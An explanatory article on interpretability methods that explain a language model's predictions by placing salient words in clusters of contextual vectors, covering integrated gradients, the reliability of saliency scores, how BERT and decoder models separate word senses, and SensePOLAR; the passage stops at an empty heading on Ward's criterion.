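# Explaining words in context with latent spaces learned by language models

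## Word vectors, layers and saliency scores

A language model converts each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes its output from those vectors. A word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so a common word has thousands of vectors in a large body of text. Several methods in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, use this dependence on context to explain individual predictions. They collect the vectors that a model produces on its training data, organise them by similarity, and show which training words have vectors close to those of the important words in a new input. Researchers call the space of these vectors a latent space because nobody labelled its regions in advance.

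The word "trump" is a verb in "Her ace will trump the king" and part of a building's name in "Reporters waited outside Trump Tower". Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) use this word in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* to introduce their method, LACOAT (latent concept attribution). They call such aspects of a word's use facets, and those they list for "trump" include a verb, a verb with a more specific meaning, tower names and family names.

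Suppose a classifier flags two online comments as toxic, and an explanation tool highlights "trump" as the most important word in both. The highlight shows a developer that the word mattered, but not whether the model responded to a verb from card games or to a politician's surname. The developer would want to fix the second case. *NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023), a web tool for exploring how models group words, gives a clearer example. A model may group "immigrant" with "resident" and "non-immigrant", or with "alien" and "illegal", and a highlight on "immigrant" doesn't show which.

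### From tokens to contextual representations

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Frequent words usually get a token of their own, and rarer words break into several. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to Google's BERT model, splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, as Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) report in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Scoring a whole word therefore requires combining the scores of its tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues add the scores, while Yu and colleagues average them. The choice matters a little because adding favours words that break into many tokens.

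The model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. In a model that ignores capital letters, every "trump" has the same embedding, apart from information about its position. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token in the sentence, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. This new vector is the token's contextual representation in that sentence at that layer. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 120 contextual representations, each a vector of 768 numbers. An explanation therefore has to specify which layer it is about.

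In an encoder such as BERT, a token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, but in a decoder, the design behind OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama and most chat models, it can draw only on what came before. A decoder's vector for a word therefore can't use later words, even when they determine the word's sense. When a decoder processes "Trump Tower", nothing from "Tower" can enter the vector for "Trump", so whatever the model computes about the building has to be in the vector for "Tower" or a later token.

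BERT also puts a special token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), in front of every input. The token doesn't represent a word, but its vector gathers information from the rest of the sentence layer by layer. A classifier that labels whole sentences uses only the final [CLS] vector. To build such a classifier, developers start with a model pre-trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa this way, but only prompted a Llama 2 chat model.

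In the last layer of the sentiment models that Yu and colleagues studied, the most salient token is [CLS], which is not a word in the sentence, so highlighting it does not mark any word. They therefore treat [CLS] as another "word" whose vectors can be grouped, and display the sentences that the grouped [CLS] tokens came from.

Grouping vectors requires a measure of closeness, and two are common. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares direction only:

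$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours. Let $a = (1, 2)$, $b = (2, 4)$ and $c = (2, 1)$. The distance from $a$ is 1.41 to $c$ and 2.24 to $b$, so $c$ is closer. But $b$ points the same way as $a$, so its cosine similarity to $a$ is 1, compared with 0.8 for $c$. Two methods can therefore find different neighbours for the same token without either being wrong. Yu and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance.

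### Integrated gradients

The highlights in the "trump" example come from saliency scores. A saliency score measures how much an input token contributed to a prediction, according to some attribution method. The simplest methods use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a problem with gradient scores using the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and a gradient score attributes none of the output to $x$, although $x$ is the only input.

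Their remedy was integrated gradients (IG). One chooses a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score for each input is the average gradient along that line, multiplied by how far the input moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

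Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance from the baseline to the input, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole output.

With two inputs, the method divides credit for the output between them. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the inputs are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the path. Multiplying by 2, the distance $x_1$ moved, gives a score of 3. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The scores sum to 6, the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the endpoint would instead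 give 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output.

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path. For the product above, their formula gives each input $3 + 3/m$, so 20 points yield 3.15 and 300 yield 3.01. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Yu and colleagues use 500. For a language model, the inputs are embeddings, so IG gives a score to every number in every embedding. Adding up the scores within a token's embedding gives the token's score.

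Completeness fixes the total. The division of that total depends on the baseline, as the same product shows for the same input (2, 3):

| Baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three rows are correct. In the last one, $x_1$ already has its final value at the baseline, so it doesn't change and its score is zero. Choosing between the rows requires deciding what "absence" means for the problem, which the formula doesn't specify.

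A black picture is a natural baseline for images, while the usual baseline for text is the all-zero embedding, which Yu and colleagues also use. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that this embedding corresponds to no valid text. They justified it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, with zero as the limit.

### How reliable the scores are

Aghababaei and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using a RoBERTa model that rates texts for agency, or how goal-directed their language is. They tried all zeros, the model's mask token, its padding token and the average embedding. To compare them, they measured how far the output moved when they removed the top-scoring words, and again when they kept only those words. The mask baseline consistently did worst, and the other three were nearly indistinguishable. They chose the all-zeros baseline,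 partly because the model's output there was closest to zero. That is mildly reassuring for LACOAT, whose models are mostly of the same type.

A more general objection applies to all such baselines. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a standard model is not trained on zero vectors or arbitrary masks. It has to extrapolate when given them, and its output need not reflect the role of the missing word. IG's whole path starts at such a vector and passes through blends that no text produces. The paper's solution is to train a model, Steerling-8B, with masked positions from the start so that it learns to handle missing words, but this doesn't help explain existing models.

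The evidence for IG on decoder models is middling. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested saliency methods on six models of roughly one to four billion parameters, using two datasets. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. IG beat random selection in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but was the best method in only one. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's final word, IG scored −0.69 (more negative is better), compared with −0.42 for random tokens and −1.56 for multiplying input by gradient. They ran IG with 20 points on the path, the bottom of the recommended range, which may have weakened its results.

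*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about a supporting paragraph, IG reached a combined score of 61.6, against 1.8 for random tokens and −3.3 for plain gradients. But the much cruder method of averaging the model's attention weights reached 72.4, and the paper's new method reached 74.8. Attention averages also scored higher than IG on the other two datasets, though the difference on film reviews was tiny.

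Both of these tests remove a token by zeroing its embedding, so they share the weakness that Madsen and colleagues describe. The way words are removed can change the results substantially. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the top fifth of tokens under each scoring method with 50 random sets of the same size, on seven decoder models and four English datasets. One test deleted all the words outside the chosen set, and a second replaced them with words from other examples. For Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words chosen by attention scores beat 86.4% of the random sets under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Under deletion, attention and gradient scores did worse than random in 18 of 56 settings.

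Basu and Chakraborty left IG out of the decoder experiments because it needs too much memory on the larger models. They did run it on BERT, where its choices beat the random ones at their significance threshold in 0% of examples on each of four datasets. Plain gradients did so in 57.4% of examples on one of the four, which consists of long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty describe IG's results on encoders as strong, which is hard to reconcile with the 0% on BERT.

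*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method which is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behavior from its scores. (Linear means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.) IG has both properties, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but IG can still beat random selection on average, as it did for Liu and colleagues. A method's attractive mathematical properties are therefore not enough reason to trust its scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a concrete question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

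*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rest on assumptions and that a score is meaningful only relative to its reference. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

In methods that build on latent spaces, saliency determines which tokens get an explanation. If it picks the wrong token, the method will describe, perhaps very well, the use of a word that didn't matter. Yu and colleagues designed LACOAT so that any attribution method can replace IG.

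### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it makes sense to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating the two, and that faithfulness needs its own definition and tests. They also wanted to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Almost any method fails on some example, so a counterexample establishes very little, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is and how often.

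A faithful explanation can easily look silly, because a classifier can learn to rely on words that have nothing to do with sentiment. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gives this as the main reason to want faithful highlights, since a developer who can see such shortcuts can repair the model or the data. Basu and Chakraborty describe a film review in which attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" while the gradient highlights "a" and "movie". Most people would prefer the attention highlights, and here the gradient's highlights were also unfaithful. In four examples where the gradient had picked "a" over the sentiment words, its selection beat none of the random sets.

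Explanations that people approve of still need to be tested on the model. Basu and Chakraborty checked whether highlights that overlapped more with human annotations were also more faithful, using three models and about 400 examples for each. They found no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value), though samples of that size could miss a weak one. One easy test is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the method's output changes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Adebayo and colleagues established in 2018 that a method whose output stays the same explains nothing about the model.

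Efforts to make scores readable tend to make them more plausible. Aghababaei and colleagues noticed that in a phrase like "are not lazy", "not" received most of the score, so they merged scores across grammatically linked words. They also set to zero any score that pointed against the overall rating. Three psychologists then judged the cleaned-up highlights and found most of them good. This is evidence that the highlights make sense to psychologists, but much weaker evidence about the model, because the cleaning had removed some of IG's output. Groups of similar words carry a greater risk of misleading readers, since a tidy list of related words is persuasive whether or not the model used what they have in common.

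### Explaining one prediction with a map of the whole model

Saliency scores are local explanations, which concern one prediction on one input. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour over a body of text. Dalvi and colleagues connect this distinction to a split in the research. One line of work studies what knowledge a model's vectors contain, but leaves open whether the model uses it. The other studies what a prediction depended on, but in units such as single words, which omit everything the vectors hold about how the word is being used. NxPlain combines the two approaches. For one film review, it marks "captures" as the most influential word, then displays the group of positive verbs to which the model's vectors assign it.

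LACOAT and its successors follow the same procedure in three steps.

1. Organise the training vectors. One runs the model over its training texts, keeps the contextual representations from a chosen layer, and sorts them without using any labels. LACOAT clusters them, and each cluster is a latent concept. Other methods learn a codebook, which is a fixed set of vectors to one of which each representation goes, or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features.
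2. Find the salient tokens of the new input, with IG or another attribution method.
3. Place those tokens in the organised space. One takes each salient token's vector from the same layer and looks up where it belongs. The training words or sentences found there are the explanation.

For the flagged comments, step 3 might supply the information the highlight left out by putting one "trump" among verbs such as "beat" and "outdo" and the other among politicians' surnames.

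Step 1 is done once per model and layer and gives a global description. Steps 2 and 3 are local and show that a token mattered and that its vector resembles certain others. Yu and colleagues infer from this which facet the model used, and they present the inference as a hypothesis. It needs testing because a vector of 768 numbers can encode that a word is a surname, that it opens the sentence and that it appears in an angry comment. The clustering may depend on the first of these properties while the classifier depends on the last. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. Even when a probe is perfectly accurate, the model may not use the property. The procedure also assumes that the vectors of a single word separate according to its uses.

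## How one word's vectors differ with context

Most common words have several uses, and linguists classify these words by how closely their uses are related. "Match" is a homonym because its two meanings, a stick for lighting fires and a game, are unrelated. "School" is a polyseme, a word with related senses, because it can mean a school's building or its staff. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021), the source of these examples, describes the senses of a polyseme as aspects, or facets, of one concept. For example, "book" means an object when a book falls off a shelf and a text when a book persuades its readers, but someone who buys a book gets both the object and the text.

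A rough test of whether two senses of a word are related is to use both in one sentence. "The book is heavy and hard to follow" sounds normal, but "The match burned my fingers and ended without a winner" sounds wrong. The test fails for some related senses. "They took the door off its hinges and walked through it" also sounds wrong, although the panel and the opening belong to the same door.

Dictionaries don't settle the matter either. In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) treated two meanings as homonyms if dictionaries gave them separate entries. The two dictionaries they used treated "drill" differently, and neither separated the senses of "novel" in "best-selling novel" and "thick novel", which are the same two facets as those of "book". They cite an estimate that about 7% of English words are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemous, so the unclear cases greatly outnumber the clear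 ones.

Yu and colleagues use "facet" more broadly, to include grammatical roles and kinds of name, so LACOAT depends on all these differences appearing as distances between vectors.

### How much the vectors vary

A model might keep a short list of vectors for each word, one per sense, or it might produce a new vector in every context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model with a different design. The main measure was self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. If a word $w$ occurs in $n$ contexts and has vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at layer $\ell$, then

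$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

A word whose vector is the same in every context has a self-similarity of 1. If three occurrences of a word have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the word's self-similarity is their mean, 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is high depends on how similar unrelated words are. If vectors pointed equally in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. In practice they crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Random words in GPT-2 have an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, and in the last layer it is almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for randomly chosen word occurrences $x$ and $y$ at the same layer:

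$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(x, y)\big]$$

The word in the example has an adjusted score of 0.2 with a baseline of 0.4, and 0 with GPT-2's baseline of 0.6. A score of 0 means that the word's occurrences are no more similar to each other than random words are.

In all three models the adjusted score fell from the lower layers to the upper ones, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0. The words with the lowest scores were ones like "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but appear in all kinds of sentences. Ethayarajh concluded that variety of context, rather than number of senses, drives most of the variation. The distance between two vectors of the same word is therefore weak evidence that the word's meaning differs.

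Ethayarajh also asked how much of a word's variation a single fixed vector could capture. The measure, maximum explainable variance, stacks the word's vectors in a matrix and uses the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$\mathrm{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

On average the answer was less than 5% after adjustment for anisotropy, in every layer of every model.

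The 5% figure probably comes from a slightly different calculation than the published formula. For vectors of equal length, the formula gives at least the unadjusted self-similarity, so it would give 60% or more for GPT-2's middle layers before adjustment, but Ethayarajh reports about 30%. The numbers make more sense if the software first subtracted the word's average vector, as statistical packages often do. In that case, the 5% is the share of the spread around the average that lies along one line, and doesn't measure how well the average itself would serve as a fixed vector. Fixed vectors can work quite well. Ethayarajh built one per word from BERT's first layer, and these beat GloVe, an older method that learns one vector per word, on seven of nine benchmarks.

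On either reading, these models don't choose from a short list of sense vectors. If a word had exactly two vectors, one per sense, all of the spread around their average would lie on the line between them. Even with ten senses, at least a ninth of the spread would lie along one line, well above 5%. A word's vectors could still form groups with a lot of variation inside each group.

### Sense clusters in BERT

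In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) looked for such groups by taking 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, computing BERT's vector for the word in each, and plotting the vectors in two dimensions. The plot for "die" has well-separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the points are arranged roughly by how many people died. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make clusters look more separate than they are, so the separation should also be measured numerically.

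For a quantitative test, they used texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense and assigned every new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This rule reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 71.1, the best result on that benchmark at the time. The same rule with ELMo's vectors scored 70.1, and always guessing the word's most common sense scored 64.8, so the gain over guessing was small. The task is hard partly because the labels split senses very finely. Trott and Bergen cite later systems that exceeded 85% with coarser lists of senses.

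The same team then tried to push a word's vector towards the wrong sense. They used "and" to join about 25,000 pairs of sentences that use a word differently, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". BERT's final-layer vector for the word was closer to the average for the wrong sense 2.43% of the time in the separate sentences and 8.23% of the time in the joined ones. Joining a random sentence did not shift the vectors' closeness to the two averages in this way, so the cause was the other use of the same word, not the extra length.

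Coenen and colleagues read this as a weakness of attention, which lets a token absorb meaning from its neighbours even when they belong to a different thought. This also matters for explanations, because if a long comment uses "trump" once as a verb and once as a surname, each vector will lie somewhat closer to the other sense's group than it would in a short comment.

### Groups or a continuum

Labelling words with dictionary senses means assigning each use to one sense or another. Several teams have instead asked people how similar two uses of a word are. Their answers show whether people judge the senses to form separate groups, and comparing those answers with model vectors shows whether the vectors follow the same pattern.

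Haber and Poesio wrote short sentences for 28 nouns such as "newspaper", which can refer to an organisation that fires an editor, a copy that gets wet in the rain or content that is satirical. Participants used a slider to rate how similar two uses of a word were, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the average ratings with the average cosine similarity of the same words' vectors. The Word2Vec row is a baseline that averages the fixed vectors of all the words in the sentence.

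| | Same sense of a polyseme | Related senses | Unrelated meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| BERT Large, last layer | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| BERT Base, last layer | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Word2Vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Cosines and slider positions are on different scales, so only the pattern within each row matters. People put related senses close to identical ones and unrelated meanings far away. BERT Large has the same order with smaller gaps, and in BERT Base the gap between same and related senses almost disappears. When Haber and Poesio clustered the vectors, homonyms and some kinds of polysemy separated clearly, but other kinds consistently did not. They had to leave out GPT-2 because all their sentences began with "The" and the noun. A decoder can't see later words, so it produced identical vectors for every use of the same noun.

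Trott and Bergen controlled the sentences more tightly. They placed 112 words in sentences that mostly differed by a single word, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat", and 77 students rated how related each word's uses were from 0 to 4. The median rating was 4 for the same sense, 2 for related senses and 0 for homonyms. Distances in BERT and ELMo separated same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs, but barely distinguished related senses from unrelated ones. This result is weaker than the one for BERT Large, possibly because the models and sentences were different. Compared with people's ratings, the model distances also underestimated how similar same-sense uses were and overestimated how similar homonyms were.

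The same pattern appears in Spanish. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, collected ratings for 102 nouns, such as "aceite", which can mean cooking oil or engine oil. Distances in BETO, a Spanish BERT, had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.61 with people's average ratings, while individual raters' correlations with everyone else averaged 0.77. Whether two uses had the same dictionary sense explained 61% of the variation in ratings, BETO's distances explained 36%, and the two together explained 66%. People's judgements therefore change fairly sharply at the boundary between senses, and BETO's distances mostly don't reflect that change.

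People's distinctions between word senses are partly a matter of degree. Nearly a quarter of Haber and Poesio's comparisons between pairs of related senses showed a significant difference in ratings, so some senses of a word are closer than others. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020), participants arranged a word's senses on a flat surface, and their distances correlated with distances in BERT.

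In BERT, a homonym's vectors tend to form separate groups, while a polyseme's form something closer to a continuum with denser patches. An algorithm that divides vectors into a fixed number of clusters will draw boundaries in both cases. The boundary probably follows a real gap for "match", but for "newspaper" it may cut through a gradual change and separate vectors that are nearly the same.

### Where decoder models separate senses

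Most of this evidence concerns BERT and related models. Results for decoders depend heavily on the layer. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found, for example, that the lower layers of Llama 2 encode word meaning better than the higher ones. The newest models in the studies below, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, date from late 2024.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models on 100 homonyms in each language, with ten sentences for each meaning. They expressed similarity in degrees, as 90 minus the angle between two vectors, and corrected for anisotropy. Their disambiguation score, or D-score, is the average similarity of two uses with the same meaning minus that of two uses with different meanings. A score of 10 means that same-meaning vectors are about 10 degrees closer in direction. Some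 of their results for English:

| Model | Type | Best layer | D-score at that layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Encoder | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| BERT-base | Encoder | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 11 of 12 | 11.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 10 of 12 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Decoder | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decoder | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Decoder | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

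The layer that best separates a word's meanings varies by model and language. GPT-2 XL separates meanings most in its last layer, and Llama 3.1 does so less than a fifth of the way up. For Chinese homonyms, however, Llama's best layer was the 24th, and its score was only 6.7. DeBERTa beat decoders about 16 times larger, though part of its lead may come from clues after the homonym, which only an encoder can use. Of the three types of model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned, BERT separated English homonyms best and XLM-RoBERTa worst.

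Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided the problem of late clues by using only sentences in which the clue comes just before the noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested Pythia, a family of decoders trained on the same data in different sizes. Distances in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in Trott and Bergen's human ratings. This rose to 59.8% in the model with 6.9 billion parameters, compared with a benchmark of 64% for agreement between people. So at least on these nouns, larger decoders come close to people in how far apart they place the uses of a word.

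Rivière and Trott also looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer has several attention heads, units that each select which earlier tokens to draw information from. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the heads that attended strongly from "lamb" to "marinated" were in layers 1 to 4, and some kept doing so when extra words came between the two. Disabling six of the most consistent heads slightly worsened the vectors in the first half of the model. By the last layers, it did no more harm than disabling comparison heads, so the model can evidently get the same information in other ways. The last layer was the best in this model, another difference from Llama.

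The most recent study suggests a more serious problem for methods based on distance. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how far apart a word's two vectors were in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. In Qwen, the median cosine distance for homonyms rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42, but the model's next-word predictions kept moving apart until the end. Scott and colleagues conclude that late vectors still hold the difference in sense, but in a form that cosine distance largely misses.

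The test sentences make this hard to accept as it stands. One pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Both sentences are the same up to and including "pen", so a decoder's vectors for "pen" must be identical. In another pair, "bank" follows "The" in one sentence and "I need to go to the" in the other, and the words about a river or money come after "bank". The vectors for "bank" differ mainly because the openings differ.

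Scott and colleagues compared their distances with those for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances for reordered sentences were much smaller (0.22 against 0.55 in Llama's middle layers). The comparison did not include pairs of quite different sentences that use a word in the same sense. The researchers also swapped vectors between sentences. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched the sentence that the vector came from. Their example for this test, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has the same flaw.

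Ma and colleagues did subtract same-meaning pairs, and their D-score also falls in the later layers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, though Llama 3 has a small second peak. The rise and fall is therefore probably real in those two families. It is still unknown whether the later layers encode sense in a form that distance can't detect. Anyone grouping a decoder's vectors by sense should compare several layers before choosing one.

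### Choosing the dimensions in advance

One can also decide beforehand which properties matter and measure each vector against them, instead of looking for groups. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) uses scales between opposite senses, such as "right" and "wrong" in the moral sense, or "right" and "left" as directions. Its 1,763 pairs of opposite senses, with example sentences, come from WordNet, a database of English word senses.

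The method runs the example sentences through BERT and averages the vectors for each sense. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction for the scale:

$$a_i = s_{-i} - s_i$$

Here $s_{-i}$ and $s_i$ are the averages for the two opposite senses. With all the directions stacked as the rows of a matrix $A$, the method then looks for a list of scores $p$ that rebuilds the word's vector $x$ as a weighted sum of the directions:

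$$A^{\top} p = x$$

Each score in $p$ is the word's rating on one scale, with the sign indicating the pole and the size indicating the strength. Before interpreting the scores, Engler and colleagues subtract the average over all words, which reduces the effect of anisotropy. The highest-scoring scales for "left" in the sense of going away differ from those for "left" as a direction, and both sets fit their senses reasonably well.

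BERT's vectors have 768 numbers and there are 1,763 scales, so infinitely many lists of scores solve the equation. The method uses the pseudo-inverse to pick the smallest solution. As a result, a word's rating on one scale depends on which other scales are in the set. For example, if a word's vector has a length of 6 along a certain direction and only one scale points that way, the word scores 6 on that scale. If a near-synonym adds a second scale in exactly the same direction, the word scores 3 on each, even though its vector hasn't changed.

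Engler and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the ratings by mixing a word's five strongest scales with five weak ones and asking annotators to choose the five that fit best. Annotators chose the top scale 87.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. They also identified the correct sense from the scales in about 95% of hand-picked examples.

Engler and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on the scores do about as well as those trained on the original vectors, for example 91.4% against 91.5% on film reviews. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one can always rebuild the original vector from the scores, and could do the same with 1,763 random directions.

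Their method's main limitation is that it has to describe every difference using its list of scales, even when none of them fits. To explain a sentiment classifier, they averaged the [CLS] vectors of positive reviews and those of negative reviews, then looked for the scales on which the two averages differed most. Two of the top five, "unpleasant" to "pleasant" and "tasteless" to "tasteful", make sense, but another, "endemic" to "cosmopolitan", is hard to connect with films.

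In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) mapped vectors onto named dimensions, which were properties from psychological studies of word meaning, and compared the same noun as subject and as object. The noun scored as more agentive, or more like something that acts, when it was the subject. Named dimensions suited this question because the researchers knew which property they wanted to measure, and a fixed scale made the two positions directly comparable.

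Clustering can reveal a distinction that no one thought to list, such as a set of surnames that all belong to politicians. SensePOLAR would rate those surnames on 1,763 scales, but the ratings might not show what the surnames have in common. Unlike those scales, though, a cluster has no name, so someone has to work out what its members share.

### Several valid groupings of the same vectors

In Chronis and colleagues' experiment, the noun's vector reflects its grammatical role even though its meaning stays the same. Each vector therefore holds several kinds of information, which in BERT seem to occupy partly separate directions. Coenen and colleagues found that 128 well-chosen dimensions were enough to identify senses about as accurately as all 768, and that these dimensions lay nearly at right angles to the directions that encode sentence structure. But random sets of 128 dimensions were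 less than two percentage points worse, so information about sense is also spread widely. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that BERT relies on as few as three dimensions for fine distinctions between parts of speech when it makes verbs agree with their subjects.

A simplified example shows what this does to clustering. Suppose a vector has only three numbers, for sense, grammatical role and position in the sentence:

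| Sentence | Sense | Role | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. The match burned my fingers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B. She struck a match | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| C. The match ended without a winner | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| D. They watched the match | −3 | −2 | −2 |

The squared distance from A to B is 0 + 16 + 16 = 32, and from A to C it is 36. A is closer to B, so two clusters would divide the sentences by sense. If position counts slightly more, with values of 2.5 and −2.5, the squared distance from A to B becomes 0 + 16 + 25 = 41, while A to C stays at 36. The clusters then pair A with C and B with D, dividing the sentences by grammar and position. Sense is still the largest single difference, but grammar and position together outweigh it because subjects usually come early.

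Both divisions describe the vectors correctly, as would four clusters of one sentence each. Real data has the same ambiguity. Ma and colleagues found that models separate a homonym's meanings more widely when they are different parts of speech, as with "fly" (an insect or a verb), than when both are nouns. Some of what looks like separation by meaning is therefore separation by part of speech.

LACOAT groups vectors by squared Euclidean distance, which gives every number in the vector the same weight. The groups therefore reflect the largest differences between vectors at the chosen layer, whether or not those differences affect the classifier's prediction.

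## Grouping BERT's word vectors into latent concepts

LACOAT's clustering procedure comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Dalvi and colleagues grouped BERT's word vectors by distance alone, then asked people what the members of each group had in common. Most earlier studies started with a category linguists already used, such as past-tense verbs, and checked whether a model's vectors encoded it.

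In the work on grouping BERT's word vectors, a concept is any group of words that share a linguistic relation, whether of meaning, grammar, word form or spelling. Examples are the names of ice-hockey teams and words that begin with "anti". Researchers still use this definition, as in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

### Ward's criterion

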